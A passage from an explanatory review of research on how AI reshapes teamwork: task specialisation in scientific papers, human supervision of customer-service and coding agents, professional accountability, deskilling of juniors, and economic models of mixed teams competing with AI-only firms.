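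OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the researchers compared later papers with those from 2022 and with the trend from 2018 to 2021. They adjusted for scientific field, team size, international collaboration and the authors' experience. The table shows the main changes. "Execution" includes analysis, experiments, checking and charts.

| Measure | Average, 2018–19 | Change from 2022 to 2025, all teams | Same change, newly formed teams |
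|---|---|---|---|
| Share of team working on ideas | 66.5% | −2.6 points | −2.7 points |
| Share working on execution | 67.7% | −0.9 points | −1.0 point |
| Share working on writing | 77.8% | −2.7 points | −3.0 points |
| Share working on coordination | 39.4% | −1.4 points | −1.6 points |
| Tasks per author | 3.22 | −0.08 | −0.087 |
| Overlap between co-authors | 0.520 | −0.018 | −0.019 |

Participation in data work and coding had been rising, but it fell below that trend after 2022. By 2025 it was back to roughly its 2022 level. Funding and resources showed no reliable change, which is reassuring because a chatbot can do little to provide a laboratory with either.

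The change was concentrated in newly formed teams, which wrote about 87 per cent of the papers. Established teams showed no statistically significant break from their earlier trends on any of these measures. Bianchini and Coroama suggest that people who have worked together before already have habits and understandings about who does what, and that changing these takes effort. A new team has to divide the work anyway, so it can take AI into account from the start.

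The researchers counted a team as established only if exactly the same people had published a paper together before, and as newly formed otherwise. Three scientists who had previously written a paper with a fourth colleague therefore counted as a new team, even if they had worked together for years. This probably makes the two groups look more alike than teams of strangers and teams of old colleagues would. Established teams were also smaller, with 4.2 members on average in 2018 and 2019 compared with 6.9 in new teams, and there were far fewer of them. A modest change would be harder to detect in that group, though models that compared the two groups directly gave consistent results.

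All the changes are small. In a team of ten, the fall in tasks per author amounts to about eight fewer task assignments across ten papers. Tasks per author rose before ChatGPT and fell afterwards, so the unadjusted average was almost the same in 2024–25 (3.21) as in 2018–19 (3.22). The study is better evidence that a trend towards broader roles reversed than that scientists were more specialised in 2024–25 than in 2018–19.

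It is uncertain whether AI caused the reversal. ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, so there was no group without access to compare against. The researchers also don't know which authors used it. They argue that no other development they know of fits the timing and the pattern. But the earlier trend includes 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic disrupted collaboration, so some of the later change could be a return to normal. Many papers published in 2023 must also have been mostly finished before ChatGPT appeared.

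The contribution statements are also a problem because authors write them and may negotiate over credit. They record whether someone took part in a task but not how much of it they did. If a chatbot took over correcting the English in every draft from a co-author, the statement would list one fewer writer and a narrower role for that co-author, even though the division of the main work had not changed.

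The effects also varied by field. Medicine departed from its earlier trend on all eight measures and economics on six, while business and the health professions showed no clear departure on any. All the papers came from one journal, and the study did not examine whether the more specialised teams did better research.

That last gap matters for the choice between arrangements. The scientists probably used AI mostly as private assistants. If fewer of them now help develop the idea, the team saves time but may lose objections from other specialties. In the launch, for example, the lawyer noticed the runners' front doors while looking at a screen that was the designer's responsibility.

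### How both patterns can occur together

OpenAI counted the subjects people asked about, while Bianchini and Coroama counted the tasks for which a team credited its members. A biologist may ask ChatGPT about statistics every day and still leave the statistics to a colleague. AI can therefore make people capable of more tasks while their teams assign them fewer.

The help page example shows how AI can move tasks between jobs. When AI makes a task quicker, whoever already has the context is more likely to do it, even if it belongs to another field. The team is also more likely to give each task to the person who can do it at the lowest cost when AI helps that person catch up faster. Both can happen within one launch. The designer might start building simple screens in code because describing them to the engineer takes longer, and the lawyer might stop writing help pages because the marketer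 can find the reasons in the thread.

The result also depends on which other specialists are available. A company with no lawyer may get no legal review unless a designer does it with AI. When there is a legal department, the designer has less reason to attempt the review, and the company has more to lose if the designer gets it wrong. This may be why OpenAI found more work across job boundaries in small companies.

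Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* predicts that specialists and generalists will coexist. Specialists would keep the jobs whose tasks are hard to separate. Elsewhere, firms would hire generalists who keep learning what AI does badly and do those tasks themselves, somewhat like employees of large Japanese companies who moved between departments throughout their careers. This is a columnist's forecast, but it follows fairly naturally from Garicano and colleagues' model. The jagged frontier makes it more plausible, because a firm can't know which gaps it will need people to fill next year.

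The essay also quotes Humlum and Vestergaard's study of Danish workplaces, which found that employers had reorganised tasks around chatbots without any measurable effect on average earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. The study could rule out effects larger than 2 per cent.

Gans warned in the first version of his paper that economists who treat jobs as fixed may even get the direction of AI's effect on wages wrong. A firm choosing an arrangement could make a similar mistake if it tests a shared agent with today's four roles, because it would measure how well the agent helps people do jobs that may no longer be the right ones. The established scientific teams barely changed how they divided their work, so the launch team may not either. The firm will probably have to reconsider the roles when it staffs the next team and decides whether that team needs its own lawyer or only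 a few hours of a lawyer's time.

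## Supervision, responsibility and skill

A lawyer who joins the launch for only a few hours will probably spend most of that time checking work done by AI. To supervise that work properly, the lawyer has to notice when something is wrong, understand it, step in while there is still time, and take responsibility for the result. Each of these gets harder as AI does more of the work.

### What a supervisor has to do

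Noticing a problem is hard because faulty work often looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code that failed an automatic check in two, and code that passed the check but contained an error in the other two. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of 71 hidden errors. In 79 per cent of the cases where they missed an error, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

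Programming knowledge seemed to help more than experience with AI. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden errors and beginners fixed 17 per cent, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did. Participants caught half of the hidden errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between. This suggests that seeing a failure makes people careful only briefly, although the numbers are small. The agent made mistakes in two-thirds of the tasks, and people may find it even harder to stay alert when mistakes are rare.

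Understanding a problem takes longer for someone who did not do the work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that agents produce plans, actions and results faster than anyone can read them. The three researchers also return to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. As a system does more, its operators get less practice and know less about what is going on, so they are least prepared when it fails. This is a position paper. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, a 2026 study of working developers, describes research in this area as mostly theory and artificial checking tasks.

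A better display may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. A list of assumptions attached to the finished launch might therefore reassure the product manager without exposing the mistake.

A supervisor needs some signal from the system to know when to step in, but too many approval requests lead to what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue", in which people stop reading what they approve.

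### An experiment in Alibaba's customer service

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of human supervision that the Chinese company Alibaba ran on its shopping platform, Taobao, in August 2024. The 647 customer service workers in the experiment worked remotely and were paid per chat. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of them to work with an AI agent and 345 to work without it. Nobody had the agent for the first two weeks, and then the first group used it for 17 days. The workers handled or supervised 680,676 chats over the whole period.

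The agent dealt only with standardised problems, which made up 5.8 per cent of the chats. A worker could watch each of these conversations and take over at any point. An algorithm also brought the worker in when the AI could not solve the problem or the customer seemed frustrated. The same worker handled all other chats from start to finish. Workers in the comparison group handled both kinds of chat themselves.

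Across all chats, the average length fell by about 3 per cent. Neither customers' ratings, on a five-point scale, nor the number of customers who came back with the same problem within seven days clearly changed. But standardised chats became about 15 per cent shorter and their ratings fell by 0.41 points, while the chats that workers handled themselves became about 2 per cent shorter and their ratings rose by 0.09 points.

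This second result is a spillover, because the AI took no part in those chats. With the AI handling some of their other work, workers switched away from each conversation slightly less often and spent about six seconds less away from it. Pay may also have contributed, because under the new process workers could earn a quality bonus on the chats they handled themselves, while pay for the standardised chats depended only on how many they completed.

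Wang and colleagues then compared 11,069 chats that the AI had started with similar chats handled entirely by people. They analysed length on a logarithmic scale and read the results directly as percentages, which is inaccurate for large changes. For example, they report that chats the AI completed alone were 64.6 per cent shorter, but their estimate corresponds to about 48 per cent. The table gives the converted figures.

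| What happened | Share of AI chats | Length | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm called the worker about a technical problem | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm called the worker about an upset customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

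Workers could rescue a chat when the AI had met a technical problem, though this took them longer than handling the whole conversation themselves. They did much worse with customers who were already upset. The algorithm tended to bring workers into those chats late, and they sent about nine messages on average, compared with ten in the other chats they took over. They asked fewer questions and offered fewer solutions, but showed as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort because they thought the conversation could not be rescued.

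The comparison can't establish that earlier intervention would have saved these chats. The researchers matched them with human-handled chats on characteristics such as the type of problem, but not on whether the customer became angry. Some of these customers might have given a low rating no matter who served them. Workers who stepped in unprompted may also have chosen chats they thought they could fix.

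Late intervention also explains only a small part of the fall in ratings. Multiplying each drop in the table by its share of chats suggests that roughly two-thirds of the total fall came from conversations the AI finished alone. Those customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, so they may have disliked dealing with the AI. Better supervision would not change their ratings unless workers took over many chats that did not seem to need them.

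### Supervising full time or part time

A firm could instead have some workers only supervise AI and others only handle complete chats. The experiment did not test this design, but Wang and colleagues expect full-time supervisors to notice trouble earlier and intervene more willingly. However, these supervisors would mostly deal with customers the AI had already frustrated, and might gradually lose touch with ordinary problems.

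| | Only supervises AI chats | Also handles complete chats |
|---|---|---|
| Service quality in AI chats | Expected to be better | Measured: ratings fell by 0.41 |
| Late intervention | Expected to be less common | Measured: poor results with upset customers |
| Spillover to other chats | None expected | Measured: ratings rose by 0.09 |
| Emotional strain | Expected to be higher | Not measured |
| Skill erosion | Expected over time | Expected to be lower, but not measured |

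Neither design is better in every row. A firm that loses many customers through angry exchanges might prefer full-time supervisors, while one with many unusual cases might prefer the mixed role. The mixed role fits the advice of Mitchell and colleagues that employers rotate supervisors and protect the skills supervision requires.

A specialist who keeps a role alongside a shared agent is in a similar position to the treated workers in the Alibaba experiment. A lawyer, for example, might check the agent's privacy text in the morning and negotiate a contract without it in the afternoon. But the spillover at Alibaba came from a system that handled fewer than one chat in 17. If AI did most of the work, checking that work could take up all the attention the AI had freed. The Alibaba workers also served customers individually, so the experiment provides little evidence about colleagues who supervise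 one agent together.

### Help alongside or a division of labour

Firms can also choose whether AI helps people throughout a task or does the first part and passes on the rest. *AI and jobs* (2025), a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, contrasts two older field experiments. In one, 5,179 customer support agents worked with a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested replies during each conversation. They resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average, and novices improved by 30 per cent. The most experienced agents gained little, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

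In the other experiment, on telemarketing, an AI chatbot screened potential customers and passed the interested ones to 40 human sales agents. Skilled agents sold more and felt more motivated. Less skilled agents became slower and reported stress, because the customers who reached them were harder to serve.

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude that help alongside the worker benefits novices, while a division of labour benefits experts. This is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in the job and the software, and 40 sales agents is a small group.

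A newer test, also at Alibaba, supports the first half of that conclusion. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 customer service agents in their first year. About half were randomly given an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. The assistant suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it, and the agent could send, edit or ignore the suggestion. On average, access made agents 8.2 per cent faster at identifying the problem and raised their ratings by 0.04 points. It did not reduce the share of customers who came back within three days.

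The average gain was small, but the effect varied widely between agents. Ratings rose by 0.81 points for the fifth of agents with the lowest previous ratings and fell by 0.28 for the fifth with the highest. Customers of the top group also came back slightly more often. These agents used the suggestions least, so blind trust in AI is unlikely to explain the decline. When they used the suggestions, they spent more time away in other chats and replied more slowly, which suggests that the tool disrupted a routine that already worked. These top agents were still newcomers, so veterans might respond differently.

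There is still little evidence for the second half. The August trial at Alibaba divided the work, but Wang and colleagues did not report whether skilled workers benefited more. A firm should therefore be wary of assuming that its experts will do well once AI takes the easy cases. A lawyer who sees only the questions the agent couldn't answer may find the work more interesting, or may find it exhausting.

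### Who signs for the work

If the launch exposes runners' addresses, someone has to answer for it. With an autonomous worker, the firm can name one owner in advance, such as the product manager. A shared agent may have acted on instructions from all four specialists, and some of those instructions may have conflicted, as happened with Google's Team Agent. Each specialist may also have assumed someone else had checked the result.

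In the United States, licensed engineers certify documents with a personal seal. The ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) lets one engineer coordinate a whole project and seal all of its engineering documents, but only if the qualified engineers who prepared each technical segment have already signed and sealed their own.

North Carolina has a similar rule. NCDOT's *Ethics Program 2026* (2026), a presentation from the state's transport department, explains that two or more professionals can certify the same work if each notes under the seal which subject they are responsible for. They must also keep records and be able to answer questions about the decisions. If anyone doubts that they were in charge, the professionals have to prove it.

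Using AI does not change who is responsible. NSPE advises engineers that "the software generated it" has never been a defence, and ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) gives engineering firms the same message.

The launch team could copy this arrangement, although most apps do not require a seal. The lawyer would sign for the sharing rules, the engineer for the code, the designer for the screen and the marketer for the announcement. The product manager would sign for the whole. The product manager's signature matters because the lawyer and the engineer could each sign in good faith despite a misunderstanding between them, like the one over "default off".

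A single owner makes it easier to know whom to ask after a mistake, but does not give that person the knowledge to prevent it. Under the engineers' rule, a coordinator could not replace the specialists' seals with their own. A firm that followed the same principle with an autonomous worker would have to bring in a lawyer and an engineer at the end, who would have to explain decisions they had no part in. The firm could still use a lone AI, but it would save less.

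The code assumes that the engineer who seals a segment also prepared it. When a shared agent drafts every segment in a single run, it is less clear how closely an engineer must direct the work to count as having prepared it. NSPE said in *AI and the Licensed Engineer* (2026), an announcement for an October event, that its working group was still examining what AI agents mean for engineers' obligations. A signature also does not guarantee a careful check. In the programming study, most of the participants who missed hidden errors were confident enough that they would probably have signed.

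### How juniors learn when AI does the simple work

Specialists usually learn to judge difficult work by doing easier work first. A junior lawyer checks routine contracts, and a junior engineer fixes small bugs. Firms can now give many of these tasks to AI, which saves money but may leave them with too few experienced people to supervise the AI later.

Employers may already be hiring fewer beginners. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that US companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of employees aged 22 to 25 by 13 per cent, while in Denmark the economic effects were below 1 per cent. These figures don't show whether the juniors who are hired learn less.

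Some experiments suggest that using AI might leave people less skilled. *Brainrot* (2026) summarises a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code than those without it, especially if they used it passively. They also did not finish significantly faster.

In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. Weaker solvers may have asked more often, which could explain part of the difference. The amount of independent thinking people did while AI was available predicted their later skill better than how often they asked for help. Feedback may encourage such thinking. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) used it to get people to take fewer answers from AI, but describes making them better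 than people who had practised without AI as a further challenge.

Evidence from real work is less clear, and the most discussed case comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths, the doctors' detection rate in procedures done without the AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections that the patients seen before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures of the doctors' performance did not fall significantly.

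A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used AI. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of procedures before, 39.5 per cent with AI and 36.3 per cent afterwards. Once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each procedure, the rates before and after AI use were about the same. The six experienced doctors showed no significant change at any stage.

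The AI therefore helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but it neither taught them to find more polyps nor made them worse at finding them. The trial had no comparison group that never used AI, and three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so it could have missed a modest effect. The doctors also still carried out the whole examination themselves, whereas a junior lawyer who only approves an agent's contracts would get much less practice.

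One reply to the concern is that juniors can learn from AI work if they can see it. Lütke (2026), in *Learning on the Shop floor*, argues this from experience at Shopify, the e-commerce software company he runs. Its agent, River, declines private messages and works only in public Slack channels, so new employees can read how senior ones frame requests before making their first. In 30 days, 5,938 employees used River across 4,450 channels. Lütke describes a support engineer who watched a colleague use it to find the right way to search the system's logs, and did the same the next day.

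Lütke also reports that the share of River's code changes that Shopify accepted rose from 36 to 77 per cent in two months, with no change of model, because employees noticed where River got stuck and wrote down what it needed to know. This is good evidence that people can improve a shared agent together. However, the acceptance rate doesn't measure what juniors learned, and Lütke is describing a tool his own company built. Shopify's *under the river* reports that the median session lasts 19 minutes and includes 50 uses of software tools, so a junior would have to read a lot to follow every step.

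If the puzzle experiment is a guide, juniors also need to practise as well as watch, by working out some answers before they see the agent's. In the launch, a junior lawyer could write down what should happen to existing users, then compare that answer with the agent's draft and the senior lawyer's corrections in the thread. This would take extra time, and confidential advice would have to stay out of the thread. With a private assistant, the junior would not see most of that exchange. An autonomous worker might leave a complete record of what it did, but the record would not include any objections from a senior lawyer.

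## Competition between mixed teams and AI-only firms

Having a senior lawyer check an agent's work and train a junior costs money, and a competitor may do neither. If a firm staffed entirely by AI can sell a similar fitness app for less, the launch team may not survive, however well its members work together. Two economic models cover this kind of competition. Neither distinguishes a shared agent from private assistants, so they are more useful for judging whether firms will keep specialists than for deciding how those specialists should use AI.

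### Workers, solvers and the cost of help

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model an economy in which people differ only in how much they know. Each person has a knowledge level z between 0 and 1 and spends their time on a piece of work that contains one problem, whose difficulty is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A person whose knowledge exceeds the difficulty solves the problem and produces one unit of output, so z is the share of problems that person can solve alone.

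Anyone who gets stuck can ask for help. Firms therefore employ less knowledgeable people as "workers", who do the routine work, and more knowledgeable people as "solvers", who handle only the problems that defeat the workers. Each request takes a fraction h of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. A team of n workers makes n(1 − z) requests on average, so the solver has no time left when

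h × n × (1 − z) = 1, or n = 1/(h(1 − z))

If a request takes half the solver's time and workers can solve half their problems, one solver can support four workers. If the workers can solve 80 per cent, the same solver can support ten.

The team solves every problem that its solver can solve. With four such workers and a solver who knows 0.9, it produces 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 units on average. The same five people working separately would produce 2.9.

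### AI that advises and AI that also produces

Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that all have the same knowledge. Advisory AI, which they call "non-autonomous", can only be a solver, answering workers' questions without taking on work itself. Autonomous AI can also be a worker, or complete a piece of work alone. Firms can combine people and AI as they like, and compete until none makes a profit.

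Computing power is plentiful in the model, so some AI is left over once firms have matched people with all the agents they can use. Leftover autonomous AI can still produce something by itself, whereas leftover advisory AI sits idle, which drives the price of advisory AI to zero. Total output is therefore higher with autonomous AI, but a person who wants an agent's help has to pay as much as the agent could have produced alone.

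The table applies the equations in the paper to one of its examples, in which people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a request takes half the solver's time, and AI can solve 85 per cent of problems. Wages are in units of output.

| | No AI | Advisory AI | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of the least knowledgeable person | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Wage of the most knowledgeable person | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |

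When the AI's advice is free, a person who knows nothing can solve every problem the AI can and keep the full output of 0.85. If the AI is autonomous, the same advice takes up half the capacity of an agent that could produce 0.85 by itself, so the person has to give up half of their output to pay for it.

Autonomous AI gives the most knowledgeable person cheap and capable workers. One expert can support about 13 of these agents and earns 0.15 from each, or about 2 in total. Advisory AI can't do the agents' routine work, and it competes with the expert to give advice.

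Weaker autonomous AI can harm the least knowledgeable workers. If its knowledge only matches an ordinary worker's, the best problem solvers switch to supervising AI. The remaining workers then have to rely on less knowledgeable solvers while competing with AI for routine work. People with exactly the same knowledge as the AI always lose, because a firm can replace them with a copy of it.

This difference may explain why novices gained the most in the customer service experiments. The software in those experiments suggested replies to workers, so the results may not apply to AI agents that handle whole conversations.

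Mixed firms survive competition in this model because an AI agent gains nothing from asking another copy of itself for help, since both have the same knowledge. Only a person who knows more can help it. An AI-only firm is therefore a single agent working alone. Ide and Talamàs also assume there is always more work than people and AI can do, which rules out unemployment. In an extension where there is enough AI to do all the available work, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job.

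### Why advisory AI is not a shared layer

These results don't show that a shared agent would help junior staff most, because "advisory" refers to what an AI may do, not to who can see and direct it. In this model, Claude Tag, which is shared, would count as largely autonomous, while a private chatbot that only answers a lawyer's questions would count as advisory.

A shared agent could therefore benefit experts more than novices if it does much of the routine work itself. The model leaves out effects that might change this, such as a junior learning from the thread or a colleague using it to find out why a decision was made.

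It also ranks everyone on a single scale of knowledge, so a lawyer knows either more or less than an engineer, but in the launch each specialist knows something the others don't.

### Why a team of specialists can beat a better all-rounder

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, give people several skills. In the example that runs through their October paper, a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, while a writer scores 1 for coding and 9 for writing. The firm's product needs both, so they measure competence with the harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply:

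competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

Alone, the coder and the writer each have a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills, which gives it a competence of 5. Each person makes up for the other's weakness, though nobody's own skills have improved. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence". In their example, working with writers raises a coder's wage from 1.49 to 4.13.

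The researchers also tested 100 people in six fields, including mathematics, science and economics, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026). A person's score in one field barely predicted their score in another, and pairs with complementary strengths did 32 per cent better than random pairs. These results support the idea that people have uneven abilities, but tests in school-like subjects don't show how well a lawyer and an engineer would build an app together.

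### The best size for a firm

In the same model, output also depends on coordination, meaning how well members work with each other. For a firm with m members and average coordination c,

output per member = competence × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

The middle factor is the gain from dividing the work. It rises quickly at first and then levels off, and φ sets its size. The last factor combines the benefit of building on colleagues' work with the attention colleagues take up. When c is below 1, this factor falls as the firm grows.

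To find the best size, take the logarithm of output per member and set its derivative with respect to m to zero:

φ/(1+m)² − (1−c)/(1+m) = 0

m = φ/(1−c) − 1

With φ = 1.75 and c = 0.75, the best firm size is 1.75/0.25 − 1 = 6 specialists. Twelve specialists therefore produce more in two firms of six (165.3 units) than in one firm of twelve (158.9 units).

Better coders and writers make a firm more productive at every size, but they don't change its best size, because competence does not appear in the formula for it. Better coordination raises the best size, from 34 at c = 0.95 to 174 at c = 0.99. When c is above 1, there is no best size, because output per member keeps rising as the firm grows.

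This makes some people more valuable than a test of their skills would suggest. In the example, two coordinators score only 1 for coding and for writing but 0.97 for coordination. A coordinator would earn 0.70 working alone, but earns 2.41 in a firm with three coders and three writers by making the other six more productive.

Other reasonable assumptions lead to a different result about size. In *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), the best size for a human team falls as agents become more capable, from 100 people without AI to 18 with AI that works ten times as fast. More capable agents let each person produce more work that the rest of the team has to fit together, so adding a person requires more coordination. Imas and colleagues count both people and AI copies as members, and assume that better task skills don't make members' work harder to combine.

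### What happens to people as AI improves

Imas and colleagues next let firms run copies of an AI at a cost of 1 each. They start with an AI that matches the average person working alone, with competence of 1.69 and coordination of 0.78. The best AI-only firm has about seven copies, each producing 4.9 units, while a specialist in a balanced human team produces 13.8.

On these figures, AI with the same coordination would need a score of about 4.7 in both skills, almost three times the average person's competence, for each copy to produce as much as a specialist in such a team. AI can therefore be clearly better than the average person and still lose to a team of people with different strengths.

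The table shows what happens to the six coders, six writers and two coordinators in the paper's examples. People could earn a wage of 0.25 outside these firms.

| AI's abilities | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage | People with jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 | All 14 |
| Average task skill and coordination | 2.90 | 1.30 | All 14 |
| Better than everyone at tasks, average coordination | 0.39 | 0.48 | All 14 |
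| Average task skill, coordination above 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 12 specialists, about 1 coordinator |
| Better than everyone at both | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 specialists |

Even average AI lowers wages, because firms can copy it freely and the extra output reduces prices. When AI becomes better than everyone at coding and writing, specialists' wages fall by about 90 per cent from their original level, though nobody loses a job. Coordinators now earn more than specialists because the AI still lacks coordination skills.

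Once AI's coordination exceeds 1, a single giant AI-only firm takes over the largest market. Specialists keep their jobs in a smaller niche market, where a giant firm can't sell enough to reach its full advantage.

Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or the structure of markets. Restrepo (2025) similarly concludes that in the long run, wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work. A mixed team could therefore survive competition while its members' pay falls, and a government or union that watched only employment would miss most of the effect.

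### Gradual and sudden displacement

To show how people might lose their jobs, Imas and colleagues raise the pay available outside these firms from 0.25 to 1, the same as the cost of an AI copy. Firms then can't cut wages as far as before and still keep their specialists.

In one case, people and AI work in the same firm. The AI's coordination is 0.96, well above the specialists' 0.75, but its task skill is only 3, compared with 5 for a balanced pair. Each specialist the firm adds improves its average skill but lowers its average coordination. The best mix at first is about 4.6 specialists in a firm of 11. When the AI's task skill reaches 3.15, the firm keeps 2.4 specialists, and at about 3.30 it keeps none. (The model allows fractions of a person, which might stand for part-time work.)

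In the other case, the AI has a task skill of 4, and its coordination rises from 0.80. By the time its coordination approaches 0.85, the specialists work in human-only teams of six that compete with AI-only firms. The human teams are cheaper until the AI's coordination passes about 0.852, when the AI-only firms become cheaper and all twelve specialists lose their jobs.

AI-only firms win because they can grow to about 11 copies of the AI and gain more from dividing the work, even though the AI never becomes as good at the tasks as the human team, whose competence is still 5. The specialists get some warning, since their wages fall from 1.14 to 1 before the jobs disappear.

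Displacement at the launch company might be gradual, with its lawyer reviewing every screen at first, then only new features, and finally nothing. It could also be sudden, with the team working as well as ever until a rival with no employees undercut its price.

Whether AI displaces people gradually or suddenly depends on whether a firm does best by mixing people and AI or by using only one of them, not on whether the AI improves in task skill or coordination. In another of the paper's examples, people and AI with nearly perfect coordination work in separate firms, and a small improvement in the AI's task skill eliminates all the human firms at once.

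Another reason the change is so abrupt is that the human teams in the example all have the same costs. If some specialists were better than others or would accept lower pay, AI-only firms would probably displace them at different times.

A shared agent might delay displacement if it helps specialists work together. If it raised their coordination from 0.75 to 0.80 at no cost, the paper's formula implies that output per person would rise by about 11 per cent. AI-only firms would then need coordination of about 0.89, instead of 0.85, to undercut the team.

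This invented example assumes that the AI-only firms don't also improve. They might, because a good record of decisions is useful to agents too. Hitzig (2025) argues that AI can let others use knowledge that only people on the spot used to have, which makes central control more efficient.

Imas and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, emphasise that their results follow from assumptions and are not forecasts. They chose the numbers to show how each mechanism works. They add that regulation, rigid contracts, limited capacity and competition between AI providers would probably stop a single AI firm from taking over a market. A law that requires a qualified person to approve certain work would have a similar effect, since an AI-only firm could not legally do that work.

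### How identical copies share what they know

People lose information when they pass work on. Imas and colleagues suggest that copies of one AI model might not, because the copies share the same training and can hand over complete files and working notes. This is one of the paper's reasons for considering coordination above 1 possible for AI.

An Anthropic experiment, described in *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026), shows that current agents often fail to share what they know. Four agents had to make a decision together. All of them knew the facts that pointed to the wrong answer, but only one or a few knew the facts that pointed to the right one. After a discussion, most families of models chose correctly in 17 to 36 per cent of runs, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in about 85 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

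The lawyer who knows about runners' front doors is in the same position as an agent with a private fact. Copies of a model evidently need more than the same training to avoid this problem, although, judging by Mythos 5, better models may overcome much of it. The result is also only limited reassurance for human teams, because an AI-only firm could give all its information to a single agent. That agent would still lack facts that nobody has written down, such as the lawyer's promise to the regulator.

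The model also puts AI-only firms at a disadvantage by assuming that all AIs are identical, which prevents these firms from combining agents with different strengths as human teams do. If one AI scored 9 and 1 and another scored 1 and 9, a firm using both would reach a competence of 5, the same as the coders and writers.

Ide and Talamàs also assume a single type of AI, because they argue that competition pushes firms towards the best model available. They find that weaker models can remain in use if they need much less computing power. But their reasoning applies to models that are better or worse overall, and is less convincing when each model is best at something different.

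### What average skills leave out

If a team's legal knowledge is measured by averaging across its members, adding two engineers to the launch would lower the average, even though the same lawyer would still look at the screen and notice the problem with home addresses.

Imas and colleagues also describe a version of their model in which firms assign each task to whoever does it best. In this version, the coder never writes and the writer never codes, so AI with equal coordination would have to score 9 in both skills to match them, compared with only 5 when skills are averaged. The main model therefore probably understates how long specialists can compete when their team divides its work well.

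Averages can also make a mixed team look better than it is. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* reports MIT research that found a capable AI can make a person's decisions worse if the person mistakes its repetition of what they already know for new evidence. The pair's combined skill then depends on what the person understands about the AI, which separate scores for the person and the AI would not measure.

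That understanding may improve with practice. People working with AI have on average done worse than the better of the two working alone, but according to a reanalysis described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, that assessment was too pessimistic. Judging by the title, the reason may be that experiments underestimate what people learn. If so, a team's results in its first month with an agent are a poor guide to how it will compete later.

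### Whether one number can describe coordination

The threshold for a giant AI firm depends on treating coordination as a single number that can rise above 1. Current measurements are well below 1. Imas and colleagues cite Ord's estimates of 0.48 to 0.68, which mean that doubling the number of agents raises output by roughly 40 to 60 per cent. They note that these estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner, a major reason to use many agents.

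The figure also varies with the task. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested teams whose agents all ran the same model, using models that are now old. Performance often improved as the team grew, reached a peak and then declined. But in formal logic and abstract algebra, adding agents lowered performance from the start. With one of the models, accuracy fell by 27 per cent as the team grew from one agent to eight, because the agents' lines of reasoning interfered with each other. A single firm might therefore need large AI teams for some of its work and one agent for the rest.

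Teams also coordinate differently as they grow. In the programming experiments of *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), messages rose from 6.1 per run with two agents to 71.3 with eight. Most of the increase came from an opening round in which agents made contact with each other. In larger teams, agents sent fewer messages to individual agents and more to the whole team. An estimate from teams of two to eight might therefore be misleading for a team of sixteen.

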